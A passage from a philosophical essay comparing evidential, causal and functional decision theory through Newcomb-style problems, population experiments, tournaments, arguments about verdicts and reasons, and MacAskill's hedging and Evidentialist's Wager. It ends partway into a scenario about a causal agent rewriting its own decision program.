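Varying the theory people hold does not always favour EDT. In the smoking lesion, neither a person's act nor her theory causes the lesion, so in the experiment the lesion is equally common whatever people do and whatever theory they hold. Those who abstain miss the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing. Greene thinks this is a better explanation of why smoking is rational than an appeal to intuition.

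Greene places three conditions on a suitable experiment. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited computing power, and the problem must be fair, meaning that the payoffs do not essentially depend on which theory an agent holds. He defends these conditions with medical comparisons. It would be absurd to fault a flu treatment for failing people who wrongly think they have flu, or to prefer a placebo because someone had poisoned every patient who received the real drug. To study agents with limited computing power, an experimenter can specify the agents' abilities, a time limit and a set of problems, then take a weighted average of the results, though she must choose the weights. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every experiment that meets his conditions.

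The choice of independent variable can affect whether we can run an experiment at all. In Death in Damascus, a standard puzzle for CDT, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death almost always predicts correctly where she will be. Whichever city she expects to be in, the other looks better. Her view of what each act would cause keeps changing, so it is hard to build a single situation that matches it. If we vary theories instead of acts, the experiment is easy to describe. Nearly everyone dies, so the better theory is the one that recommends the more pleasant city. If the agent can also pay 1 dollar to let a truly random coin decide, half of those who pay will survive, and the experiment favours a theory that recommends paying.

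### When the agent acquires its theory

An agent's theory can influence a prediction only if the agent has the theory before the prediction is made. Greene therefore starts his experiment at the point when the agent can adopt a theory. He concedes that if the prediction was made before the agent was born, the case doesn't test the agent's theory. It might test the process that produced the agent, but he regards that as a different subject.

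This concession shows that his measure is not neutral. FDT and EDT agents would take one box in such a case no matter how early the forecast was made, so they have reason to object to a measure that excludes it. A causal decision theorist has less reason to object, because Greene counts the causal consequences of theories much as CDT counts the causal consequences of acts.

Greene uses his approach to assess three rules that philosophers had proposed to bring rationality closer to success, and timing causes problems for all three.

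The philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" considers which acts it would have been best to plan in the past. As Greene restates the rule, an agent should perform an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that includes it maximises expected utility. The rule does not specify the earlier time, which matters in Newcomb's problem because the best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the prediction has been made. Gauthier later retreated to the view that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. This still works for assurances, such as the hitchhiker's promise to pay, since paying is better than never having promised and dying in the desert. But it fails for threats, because carrying out a threat of retaliation that didn't deter usually leaves the agent worse off than if she had never made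 it.

Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" avoids Gauthier's ambiguity by relying on resolutions the agent actually makes. When she sees that a plan is best, she resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolution even if another act then looks better. Someone who hears about Newcomb's predictor in advance can resolve to take one box. But philosophers usually assume that the agent first learns of the prediction when she is in front of the boxes. She has made no resolution by then, so under McClennen's rule she takes both.

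Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" replaces actual resolutions with hypothetical ones. The agent follows the comprehensive strategy, a plan with an act for every possible decision problem, that she would have bound herself to from the standpoint of her initial credences. These are the probabilities she would assign before receiving any evidence. With s for a strategy, w for a possible world and ic for the initial credences, the strategy's value is:

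value of s = Σ ic(w : s) × U(w)

Meacham leaves open whether the colon stands for a causal or an evidential connection, and Greene finds a problem with each reading. On the evidential reading, people who follow the rule abstain in the smoking lesion. On the causal reading they smoke, but it is unclear what they should do in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast at noon on July 1, 2017, and an agent without any evidence does not know the date. Binding herself to take one box would cause the million to be there if the forecast is still to come, but would only cost the agent 1,000 dollars if it has already been made. With a nearly perfect predictor, one-boxing is the better strategy only if the probability that the forecast is still to come exceeds 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.001. But it is hard to say what probability an agent with no evidence should give to a date.

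Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem because it relies on the output of the agent's decision function rather than on causation and time. Using FDT would mean giving up the causal standard he uses to choose between theories, and he leaves FDT for others to test.

### Imposing one theory on a population

We can also write this kind of experiment as a set of equations. Sjölander's June 2026 preprint, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses nonparametric structural equation models, a standard tool in causal statistics. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes and a background term, which stands for everything else that influences it. "Nonparametric" means that the form of the equations isn't specified. An agent is one complete set of values for the background terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. An intervention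 (the "do" in CDT's formula) replaces a variable's equation with a value we choose.

Sjölander adds two variables to the usual ones, D for the agent's decision theory and M for the agent's subjective model of the world. His measure is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if someone set every agent's decision theory to d. He imagines a legislator or public official who can influence how people make decisions, perhaps through education, and wants to know which theory to promote. He does not use the EDT or CDT formula as the measure because both rank acts, and comparing theories requires one measure that applies to all of them.

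He then proposes personal decision theory (PDT). He defines CDT and EDT in terms of average utility in the population, while PDT picks the act with the highest expected utility for the particular agent. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would have a utility of 1 if they smoked and 0 if they did not, and the other 40 per cent would have the reverse. CDT agents who know only the averages will all smoke, and their average utility will be 0.6. PDT agents who know which group they belong to will each do what suits them, so their average utility will be 1.

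Sjölander proves that PDT does at least as well as every other theory on his measure, assuming that agents have correct models of whatever their theory requires them to consider and that a theory affects utility only through the act it recommends. Under the same assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT and any other theory that has everyone perform the same act.

The result about PDT depends mostly on the assumption of correct models, which requires a PDT agent to know exactly how much utility each act would bring it, while CDT and EDT agents know only averages. If acts are all that matter, an agent with this knowledge can hardly do better by following another rule. CDT as philosophers normally define it uses the agent's own probabilities, so a CDT agent with the same knowledge would make the same choices. Sjölander suspects that some writers have understood CDT this way. His theorem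 is therefore more about the value of personal information than about how to use the information one has.

Newcomb's problem can violate the other assumption. A predictor might observe things that a person's decision theory affects, such as eye movements, body language and neural activity. The theory then influences what is in the box as well as what the person takes. With the usual prizes, the measure is:

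E(U(d)) = 1,000 × P(agent takes both) + 1,000,000 × P(predictor forecasts one box)

Both probabilities assume that everyone in the population follows d. CDT and PDT agents take both boxes, and EDT agents take one if the predictor is accurate enough. CDT does better than EDT only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box forecast by less than 0.001. If the forecast always matches the choice the theory recommends, EDT agents get $1,000,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. If the predictor uses only facts that a theory cannot affect, such as age and education, CDT agents get $1,000 more than EDT agents. Greene gets the same results by varying theories and acts.

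It therefore matters how actual predictors work. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) argues that Newcomb's problem could realistically arise, because the predictor need only be accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, and that taking both is rational in such cases. With the usual prizes, 50.05 per cent accuracy is enough, and a predictor could reach that using facts about a person's background. On Sjölander's measure, CDT would do better than EDT against that predictor. But if the predictor also had even slight evidence of the person's decision theory, EDT could do better.

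Measuring by intervention presupposes a causal standard. E(U(d)) has the same form as CDT's formula, with an act replaced by the adoption of a theory. An evidential decision theorist could instead propose E(U | D = d), the average utility of people who hold d of their own accord. Suppose the predictor looks only at education, which influences people's choice of theory so strongly that her forecasts are 99 per cent accurate. EDT's existing followers will average 990,000 dollars and CDT's 11,000. Yet if the official made everyone follow EDT, the forecasts would stay the same, and each person would get 1,000 dollars less than under CDT. The evidential measure therefore ranks EDT higher and the causal measure ranks CDT higher, for the same reason that the two theories rank acts differently.

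An official choosing what to teach wants to know what her teaching would change, so the causal question seems to be the right one for her. The causal measure does not help a CDT agent defend two-boxing in general, because it favours one-boxing whenever the forecasts respond enough to people's theories. But it doesn't settle what an agent already facing the boxes should do, because that agent is not in the official's position.

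### Which problems are fair

Greene's approach needs a way to exclude problems rigged against a theory. Since anyone can invent such a problem, Yudkowsky and Soares hope only for a theory that matches or beats all its rivals in fair problems. They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to another theory.

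They also describe a case that shows how hard it is to make the definition precise. Fiona, their example of an FDT agent, plays a game in which an experimenter has a copy of her and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while a CDT agent might win. Everyone faces the same rule, and the experimenter checks only what players do, yet the game seems unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare her result with a CDT agent's result when the experimenter has a copy of him instead. They do not know of a principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

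In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) describes how to construct a problem case for any decision theory. One could take this to show that every theory does worse than some other theory on some problem. Skalse also considers a reply that defines equivalence between decision problems so that the argument fails, but notes that this definition would also affect how we compare theories in familiar cases, including Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers face equivalent problems if problems count as equivalent whenever each agent faces an accurate model of herself, but usually not if equivalence requires the same amount of money in the boxes.

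The word "behaviour" in the definition of a fair problem is also unclear. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has written a program that, once running, will publish a secret and do $1,000,000 of damage to both her and her victim unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents would pay once the program is running, so they get blackmailed. An FDT agent refuses, because a policy of refusing usually keeps her from running it.

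Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of mistaking a refuser for someone who would pay. On average a refuser loses 900 dollars, while someone who pays loses 1,000, so FDT does better. But among the agents who receive a blackmail letter, each refuser loses 1,000,000 dollars and each payer loses 1,000. In both comparisons, the outcome depends only on what agents do or would do, so the requirement of fairness does not determine whether to include agents who received no letter because they would have refused.

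### Tournaments

Perhaps we could put followers of different theories into a simulated world and see who prospers. Topper did this with FDT and CDT agents in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020). A typical run starts with about 10,000 agents and pairs them at random for about 100 rounds. The program then copies 1 per cent of the agents, favouring high earners, and removes another 1 per cent, favouring low earners, so the more successful types spread over many generations.

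In one tournament, agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal about its opponent's type that is right 90 per cent of the time. A third of the agents follow FDT, a third always cooperate, and a third always defect, as CDT agents do in this game.

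If the FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent, they average 6.8 points in the first generation, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, so the FDT agents start to spread. Topper concludes that FDT performs well in games like this. He leaves out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity, but EDT also favours cooperating with an opponent who reasons in the same way, so outperforming CDT doesn't show that FDT is better than EDT.

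With the same payoffs, the ranking can also change. Suppose the signals carry no information, and three-quarters of the agents follow FDT while the rest follow CDT. An FDT agent expects 5.5 points if its procedure outputs "cooperate", because three-quarters of its opponents will cooperate too, and only 4 if it outputs "defect". It therefore cooperates. The CDT agents defect against everyone and average 8.5 points, so CDT would spread. Yet a population made up entirely of FDT agents would average 7 points, and one made up entirely of CDT agents would average 4. The theory that an official should impose on everyone can thus lose to its rival in a mixed population. (Sjölander's models leave out interactions between agents, so this conflict does not arise in them.)

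The result also depends on which problems the agents face, and how often. With the figures used earlier, an EDT agent gains 979,000 dollars more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and 1,000 dollars less in the smoking lesion. EDT agents therefore earn more overall if they face the smoking lesion fewer than 979 times for each Newcomb's problem. *How can we compare decision theories?*, an early post on LessWrong, discusses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. The best strategy there also depends on the opponent. Defecting is best against a player who always defects, but continuing to cooperate is usually best against one who cooperates until betrayed.

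If an agent knew how often it would face each type of problem, it could use a tournament to find out which theory would earn the most in that environment. That result may be all a designer needs, but it would not persuade a two-boxer that one-boxing is rational.

### Whether the theories face the same problem

All these measures compare how theories perform in the same problem, but some writers doubt that FDT and CDT agents ever face the same one. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the complaint that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". *You’re Not One “You”*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the two sides talk past each other because they have different ideas of what "you" are.

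On this view, CDT treats an agent as a physical thing, such as one person, while FDT in effect treats it as an algorithm that can run in several places at once. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent therefore chooses for one prisoner, and an FDT agent chooses for both because both run the same decision procedure. The FDT agents get more money because of what they take themselves to be, which may not mean they choose better.

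People could earn the same money with a much worse idea of what an agent is. Followers of a "genetic decision theory", for example, would regard anyone with the same genes as the same agent. A follower would cooperate with her identical twin, expecting the twin to cooperate too, and would say that her theory outperforms CDT, but we would not conclude that people with the same genes are the same agent.

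People who make this objection want to settle what an agent is before comparing theories. If agents are algorithms, we should compare FDT with a version of CDT for algorithms, and the only difference is that FDT is updateless. If agents are physical things, FDT becomes an updateless version of ordinary CDT. FDT's advantage over EDT in the smoking lesion might also disappear. An EDT agent that thinks of itself as an algorithm could reason that it would be smoking because its theory recommends smoking, and that smoking for this reason is no evidence of the lesion. It would then smoke, as an FDT agent would.

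One reply is that the genetic theory is mistaken about the world. Identical twins often make different choices. If one follows the genetic theory and the other follows CDT, the first will cooperate, the second will defect, and the first will get nothing. By contrast, two correct runs of one algorithm on the same input do give the same output. On this reply, we can check how closely two agents' choices match and then measure performance. But then the genetic theory fails because its predictions are false, and we can establish that without deciding how to measure success.

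Some defenders of FDT say that CDT makes a similar mistake because its followers ignore the copies of themselves inside predictors. But a CDT agent can know that the predictor ran an exact copy of her, and leave the copy out of her calculation only because nothing she does now will affect it. She and an FDT agent could agree about every physical fact in the case, including how often predictions match choices, and still choose differently.

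Yudkowsky and Soares favour cooperating with an exact twin because it brings in more money, and they reach that result by a comparison that CDT agents reject. Someone could instead treat it as obvious that we should cooperate with the twin, and reject any account of agency that implies otherwise. We could then learn something about what agents are by comparing FDT with CDT.

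## Choosing a theory by principles or by hedging

If every measure of success assumes some view about what to compare, an agent could try to choose between decision theories without measuring success. It could ask which theory has more convincing principles, or it could give some weight to each theory instead of picking one.

### Verdicts and reasons

Philosophers often test decision theories against cases. For example, most people feel that one should smoke in the smoking lesion, so they count it as a mistake that EDT recommends abstaining. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that this gets the order of justification wrong. He imagines a clever friend who played a new dice game at a casino, with rules too complicated for him to work out the odds. The friend found it obvious that he should play, and inferred from this that he should assign high probabilities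 to the winning outcomes. DiGiovanni thinks that decision theorists reason similarly when they start from "I should cooperate with my twin" and look for a theory that implies it.

DiGiovanni argues that saying one should choose an act means claiming that there are decisive reasons for it. Any justification for this verdict must come from those reasons, so a strong feeling that the verdict is right adds nothing to them. A reason identifies something about the act that makes it worth choosing, and it can be convincing without further support. One of his examples is that we should prefer one act to another if it would certainly cause better consequences.

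Verdicts can still help us find reasons. The verdict about smoking points to the idea that choosing is not about managing the news, and the one about the twin to the idea that she is logically guaranteed to cooperate if and only if the agent does. But acting on that guarantee looks a lot like managing the news. DiGiovanni would weigh the two ideas directly. If he concluded that the guarantee matters only as good news, he might accept news management after all, whatever he feels about the smoking case.

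He cites Joe Carlsmith on free will as an example of the right kind of argument. Carlsmith argues that if physics fixes both the past and the future, it is no stranger to see oneself as making a difference to the past than to the future, and managing the news then seems less objectionable. The argument does not rely on a verdict about any case.

Working backwards can also affect an agent's goals. Suppose a stranger the agent knows to be truthful asks for 5,000 dollars that would otherwise go to a malaria charity. In return, he will roll a trillion-sided die and turn the accessible universe into a utopia if it shows a seven. Most people feel they should refuse, and one way to get that result is to put an upper limit on utility. DiGiovanni objects that a utility function should express how much the agent values each outcome. Someone who changes it to fit the verdict has not asked whether a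 utopia really is worth a trillion times as much as a life. A self-modifying agent that reasoned this way could rewrite its goals while believing it was only correcting how it makes choices.

### Reflective equilibrium and its rivals

Many philosophers would defend the use of verdicts by appealing to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases to each other until they fit. Any judgement can be revised, but it gains support by cohering with the rest of what we believe after reflection. DiGiovanni objects when defenders of the method let verdicts directly support principles, because a verdict has no force beyond the reasons for it, but he doesn't object to using the method to discover reasons.

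He also denies that his view leads to an infinite regress, in which every reason needs another to support it. Some reasons may need no support, and others may support one another.

A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that we trust principles partly because we agree with their verdicts. If a plausible principle implied that we should take a $1 bill instead of a $100 bill, with nothing else at stake, we would suspect the principle before we could say what was wrong with it. Our strongest verdicts about cases may rest on reasons we cannot yet put into words.

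DiGiovanni answers that intuitions are good predictors where we have plenty of feedback. We often feel that an act is right and soon find a simple reason for it, but we have much less experience of finding subtle reasons that take years to articulate. He says he would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's verdicts reliably predict such reasons. This is a good argument against relying heavily on verdicts in strange cases, though limited feedback does not show that the verdicts are wrong.

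Appealing to principles may not lead CDT and EDT agents to agree either. A CDT agent will be convinced by the principle that one should prefer whatever would certainly cause better consequences, but an EDT agent will reject that principle in Newcomb's problem. If each still finds its own principle convincing after reflection, each will keep its theory.

A pragmatist about decision methods rejects appeals to principles that seem obvious, and holds that only practical considerations can justify a way of deciding, because decision theories are about practical results. The pragmatist considers preferences unsound if they could lead to a bad practical result in some possible situation relevantly similar to the agent's own. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. After three swaps, a trader could leave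 it with the fruit it started with and three cents less. The pragmatist counts this against the preferences whether or not such a trader exists.

Because only relevantly similar situations count, pragmatic arguments support conditional rules, which specify how an agent should choose if certain conditions hold, but not a rule as general as "always maximise expected utility".

DiGiovanni accepts that his own reasoning would arguably undermine most arguments of this kind. Even if a pattern of choices would lose money across several imagined trades, that does not explain what is wrong with preferring one option in the situation at hand. An agent worried about such trades could commit to refusing them without changing its preferences.

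On the pragmatic view, some decision methods look clearly improvable. CDT and EDT agents can agree that it is bad to pay for a series of swaps that leaves them with what they started with, since refusing would certainly have left them better off. They cannot agree in this way about two-boxing.

### Whether circular support is always worthless

The circularity may be unavoidable. In a debate on LessWrong, Chris Leong argued that we can understand counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise, only by already thinking counterfactually. The circularity objection makes a similar point about comparing decision theories. Leong thought the circularity might be tolerable, since the alternative could be to stop at an assumption with no support.

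The obvious objection is that some circular arguments are worthless. If a man says that you owe him money because you owe him money, he has given you no reason to pay. There are endless arguments like his, so anyone who accepts one circular argument has to explain why we should reject the others.

Judging a decision theory by its own standard is circular, but the result is more informative if the theory could have failed. A theory that ranked a rival above itself would have a problem that its supporters could not dismiss as their opponents' bias. But passing this test supports a theory over its rivals only if the rivals fail it.

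*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, a reply to Leong, tries to ground the circle in something outside it. It argues that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the actual causal structure of the world determines which flourish. Selecting agents for their ability to bring about certain consequences therefore favours agents that reason causally.

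This may explain why we ask what would have happened otherwise, and why the habit is useful. It helps less in choosing between CDT and its rivals, because evolution, like a tournament, could favour one-boxers if predictors often rewarded them.

### Spreading credence over theories

An agent that finds the arguments inconclusive could treat the theories as it treats rival hypotheses, and give each a credence. Nozick briefly raised this idea in the 1990s. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, developed it into what he calls meta decision theory, and he published a version of the argument as a journal paper in 2016. With D for a decision theory, C(D) for the agent's credence in it and V_D(a) for the value it assigns to an act, the rule is:

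meta expected value of a = Σ C(D) × V_D(a)

In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, one-boxing is better by 979,000 dollars according to EDT, and two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars according to CDT. An agent that considers only these two theories, and values each extra dollar equally, will take one box if its credence in EDT is above about 0.1 per cent. MacAskill values each extra dollar less as the sums grow, so he puts his own stakes at about 99 to 1. He would still take one box with a credence in EDT of 2 per cent.

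MacAskill's main evidence is that our intuitions seem to depend on the stakes. Suppose a transparent box holds a stick of gum, and an opaque box holds the means to save a million lives if the predictor expected the agent to leave the gum. MacAskill finds it clear that one should leave the gum. Now suppose the transparent box holds the means to save a million lives, and the opaque box holds the same plus a stick of gum if the predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box. He finds it clear that one should take both. EDT favours taking only the opaque box in both cases and CDT favours taking both boxes, so neither theory explains why the intuition changes. Hedging between them does, because in the first case the choice affects a million lives according to EDT but only a stick of gum according to CDT, and in the second case the stakes are reversed.

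Hedging can even favour an act that neither theory recommends. If the agent faces these two choices together, CDT recommends taking everything and EDT recommends taking only the opaque boxes. MacAskill thinks that the agent should leave the visible gum and take the visible means of saving a million lives. The agent would know that neither theory ranks this act best, but it would avoid risking a million lives for a stick of gum.

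Nozick preferred to say that the causal and evidential principles both have force, and that the weights measure this force rather than our uncertainty. That would make the mixture a rival decision theory to CDT and EDT. MacAskill objects that this view leaves the weights unexplained, whereas an agent already has credences.

Sensitivity to stakes also changes how strongly our intuitions about Newcomb's problem support a theory. MacAskill describes a version with equal stakes, where one-boxing pays 20 dollars or nothing and two-boxing pays 30 or 10. He used to call himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", but he feels almost no pull towards one box here. He concludes that the usual intuition justifies only a small credence in EDT. With the usual prizes, a small credence is enough to justify one-boxing, so he can take one box while thinking CDT much more likely to be correct.

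### The Evidentialist's Wager

For some agents, the stakes may nearly always favour EDT. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues this using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A holds one dose. Box B holds ten if a 99 per cent reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. Each dose saves one life, and the agent wants to save as many lives as possible, wherever they are.

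According to EDT, taking one box saves 9.9 lives on average, and taking both saves 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8. According to CDT, taking both saves one more life than taking one. An agent with a credence of 1 per cent in EDT and 99 per cent in CDT weighs 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in favour of one box against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in favour of both, so it takes both.

The universe may contain many other agents who reason similarly and face similar choices. If our agent takes one box, that is evidence that they will too. Suppose this evidence raises the probability that each of them takes one box by one percentage point. With n such agents, the difference according to EDT becomes 8.8 × (1 + 0.01n). The difference according to CDT is still one life, because the agent's choice has no effect on what the others do.

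| Other correlated agents | Lives at stake according to EDT | Weighted by 1% credence | Lives at stake according to CDT | Weighted by 99% credence | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.8 | 0.088 | 1 | 0.99 | Both boxes |
| 1,025 | 99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 888.8 | 8.888 | 1 | 0.99 | One box |

MacAskill and colleagues consider these assumptions conservative. They cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. Even if the agent's credence in EDT were one in a million, about 11.4 million correlated agents would be enough. The argument also works for an agent that is unsure between CDT and FDT, because FDT also takes account of agents who reason the same way.

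If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many exact copies of the agent, which appears to make the wager even stronger. However, the agent then has to compare outcomes that each contain infinitely many saved lives. One proposal is to compare expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent, and to prefer an act if it stays ahead from some size onwards. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough. But the proposal can rank one world above another even when both contain the same people at the same levels of welfare, only in different places. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and claim only that anyone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds will probably accept a view that supports the wager.

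### Objections to the wager

An agent would have to be almost certain that EDT is wrong to give it no credence. It could base that certainty on judging that EDT gives a clearly wrong answer in some fair problem. For example, EDT agents will pay certain blackmailers whose letters are evidence about a disaster that paying cannot prevent. But DiGiovanni distrusts this kind of verdict. Even if the agent rejected EDT, the wager would still work for FDT.

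Another objection is that some agents may tend to do the opposite of what our agent does. If the universe contains as many of them as agents who choose as ours does, their effects cancel out. EDT then ranks the options equally, and CDT determines the choice. MacAskill and colleagues think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. If the opposites were more numerous, EDT would favour taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT than under CDT. An agent in a very large and uniform universe might find a near balance less surprising than they do, but even a small imbalance among a huge number of agents could outweigh a single life.

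The wager also assumes that we can measure the stakes of different theories on one scale. This is a serious difficulty for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, because the theories may value different things. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare. CDT and EDT differ only in the probabilities they use, so we can apply both to the same utilities and measure the stakes in lives under each.

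Critics might say that this unfairly favours EDT. A similar worry arises about total and average utilitarianism, which rank outcomes by the sum and by the average of everyone's welfare. If both theories give equal importance to a change in a world with one person, then in a world of a billion people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is a billion times more important on the total view than on the average view. An agent that hedged between them would nearly always follow the total view.

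MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale sometimes favours CDT. In their example, box A holds 10,000 dollars for a good charity and box B may hold 20,000. The agent has an evil twin who always makes the same choice. His boxes hold half as much money, and he gives his winnings to a charity that undoes the good. For CDT the stakes are 10,000 dollars. For EDT they are 4,800, because the twin's choice cancels half of the 9,600 that would otherwise be at stake.

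The example shows that EDT does not win automatically, but not that sharing utilities is the only reasonable way to set the scale. Someone could instead give the theories equal influence by rescaling each one so that the same amount is always at stake. With two theories and two options, the agent would then follow whichever theory it found more credible, and the number of correlated agents would make no difference. An argument for using the shared utilities would have to explain why a theory should have more influence when it implies that more is at stake. Our intuitions about gum and lives somewhat support giving it more influence, though they are themselves verdicts about cases.

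### The rule that does the weighing

A rule for weighing decision theories is itself a decision rule, so the disagreement between EDT and CDT can recur over which rule to use. In MacAskill's example, an agent named Sophie has 51 per cent credence in EDT and 49 per cent in CDT. Taking one box would save 2 million lives if the opaque box is full and none if it is empty. Taking both would save 3 million if it is full and 1 million if it is empty. Before choosing, Sophie is almost certain that the opaque box is full, but she would expect it to be empty if she learned that she had taken both. She also thinks that what typical people do in such problems is good evidence about which theory is correct, and that she is typical. Her credence in EDT will rise to 52 per cent if she takes one box, and her credence in CDT will rise to 60 per cent if she takes both.

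| Credences used for weighing | Value of one box (millions of lives) | Value of both boxes (millions of lives) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those she has now (causal weighing) | 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 2 = 2 | 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 | One box |
| Those she would have after the act (evidential weighing) | 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 2 = 2 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.2 | Both boxes |

MacAskill points out that evidential weighing foreseeably saves fewer lives here, so the "why ain'cha rich?" argument now counts against the evidential side. He takes this as support for causal weighing and some support for CDT. This reply is fair against anyone who defends EDT with that argument, but someone who thinks that comparing winnings begs the question will think so here too.

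Sophie could also divide her credence among rules for weighing theories. Some philosophers defend a rule called My Favourite Theory, under which an agent acts on the theory it finds most credible and ignores the rest. If she gives some credence to this rule and some to hedging, she seems to need a third rule to weigh them, and then a fourth to weigh the third against its alternatives.

Moving to a higher level does not always settle the choice. In another of MacAskill's examples, an agent has a credence of 18/23 in a risk-neutral rule and 5/23 in a risk-averse one, and has the same credences about the corresponding rules at every higher level. According to the risk-neutral rule, option A is better than B by 1 unit. According to the risk-averse rule, B is better by 4. Risk-neutral weighing then favours B, since 5/23 × 4 is more than 18/23 × 1. Risk-averse weighing uses square roots, which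 shrink the 4 to 2, so it favours A, and by a margin four times as large. Each rule now favours the option the other favoured before, and they swap again at every higher level without end.

MacAskill replies that stopping after weighing the first-order theories is not especially arbitrary, since ordinary decision theory already considers only some of an agent's uncertainty. He adds that the regress does no harm when the agent has credence only in rules that favour the same act. Causal and evidential weighing nearly always agree, because an agent's choice is rarely evidence about which decision theory is correct. If the rules never settle on an answer, he thinks there may be no fact about which act is most rational.

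Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, gives conditions under which the hierarchy does settle. The values converge for any finite set of acts if the agent can measure on a numerical scale how worthwhile each option is and accepts some further conditions, which are too weak to pick out any one decision theory. MacAskill's example does not settle, so it must violate at least one of these conditions. An agent that met them all could act without being certain of a rule at any level, but it would still need a reason to accept the conditions.

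A third response stops the regress by treating at least one norm as an evaluative standard that applies to every agent, whatever its credences. The norm might be a first-order theory such as CDT, in which case an agent that doubted CDT would still be irrational to act against it. It might instead be a rule for weighing theories, which would leave hedging in place. This leaves open which norm has that status, and people who disagree about CDT and EDT can disagree about that too.

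MacAskill and colleagues consider the regress a major challenge and leave open whether agents ought to hedge at all. They are also unsure what kind of "ought" this would be. In ethics, one can say that a moral theory determines what is morally right and hedging determines what is rational. But decision theories are already theories of what is rational, so it is not obvious that the same distinction works for them.

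### What a hedging agent can revise

An actual agent can act without solving the regress, because the last rule its code applies determines its choice. If that rule weighs several decision theories, the agent can change how much it relies on each without changing its code. A good argument might reduce its credence in CDT from 90 per cent to 10, and it would then choose differently.

A hedging agent also has a reason to look for good arguments. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that, just before choosing between the boxes of medicine, the agent can pay 5 dollars for a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. An agent certain of EDT or CDT would rather keep the money and choose immediately, taking one box if it follows EDT and both if it follows CDT. A hedging agent can value the book because what it learns might change its choice and save lives. It can therefore treat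 CDT and EDT as hypotheses to investigate, though this makes sense only if there is a fact about which theory is correct, which an anti-realist denies.

The weighing rule is harder to revise because the agent has to judge any proposed replacement with the rule it already has. The rule matters because, as Sophie's example shows, two agents could agree about every argument for CDT and EDT, hold the same credences in both theories, and still make different choices because one weighs causally and the other evidentially.

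Hedging agents with the same weighing rule and the same credences can also follow different decision theories in practice if their final goals differ. An agent that wants to save lives anywhere in the universe has reason to follow EDT in the wager, and an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, might too. An agent that cares only about its own winnings gains nothing when distant agents do well, so the wager gives it no reason to follow EDT. The choice between a fast search algorithm and a slow one does not depend on final goals in this way.

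## What a causal agent would turn itself into

An agent that reconsiders its decision theory has to judge the alternatives by the theory it already has. We can therefore find out what a CDT agent would become by applying CDT to the act of writing a new program that makes all of the agent's later choices. Assume at first that the agent can write any program, that writing it uses no resources, and that the agent's beliefs and goals carry over unchanged.

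Soares (2014), in *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, set out to explain why any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would stop using it "in short order". Yudkowsky and Soares later made the more precise claim that, by CDT's own standard, the agent should stop using CDT in future problems like Newcomb's, where others predict the agent or reason as it does, but keep using it in any such problem already under way.

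Arbital shows why a CDT agent would want to change. Suppose a predictor will visit at 7:30. At 7:00, a CDT agent might pay $100 to have an armed assistant stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the thousand dollars behind. At 8:00, after the predictor has gone, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away if it unexpectedly got the chance, even if it believed the predictor had foreseen this and left box B empty. The agent wants money at both times, but its choice can affect the prediction only at 7:00. Rewriting its own code would bind the agent as the assistant does, without the fee.

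### Two scans and one rewrite

Suppose the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7:00. Later that morning its successor will face two Newcomb problems with the usual prizes. One predictor scanned the agent at 6:00, and the other will scan the successor at 8:00. Each has a 99 per cent chance of correctly predicting the successor's choice. The 6:00 predictor can do this because she foresees the rewrite.

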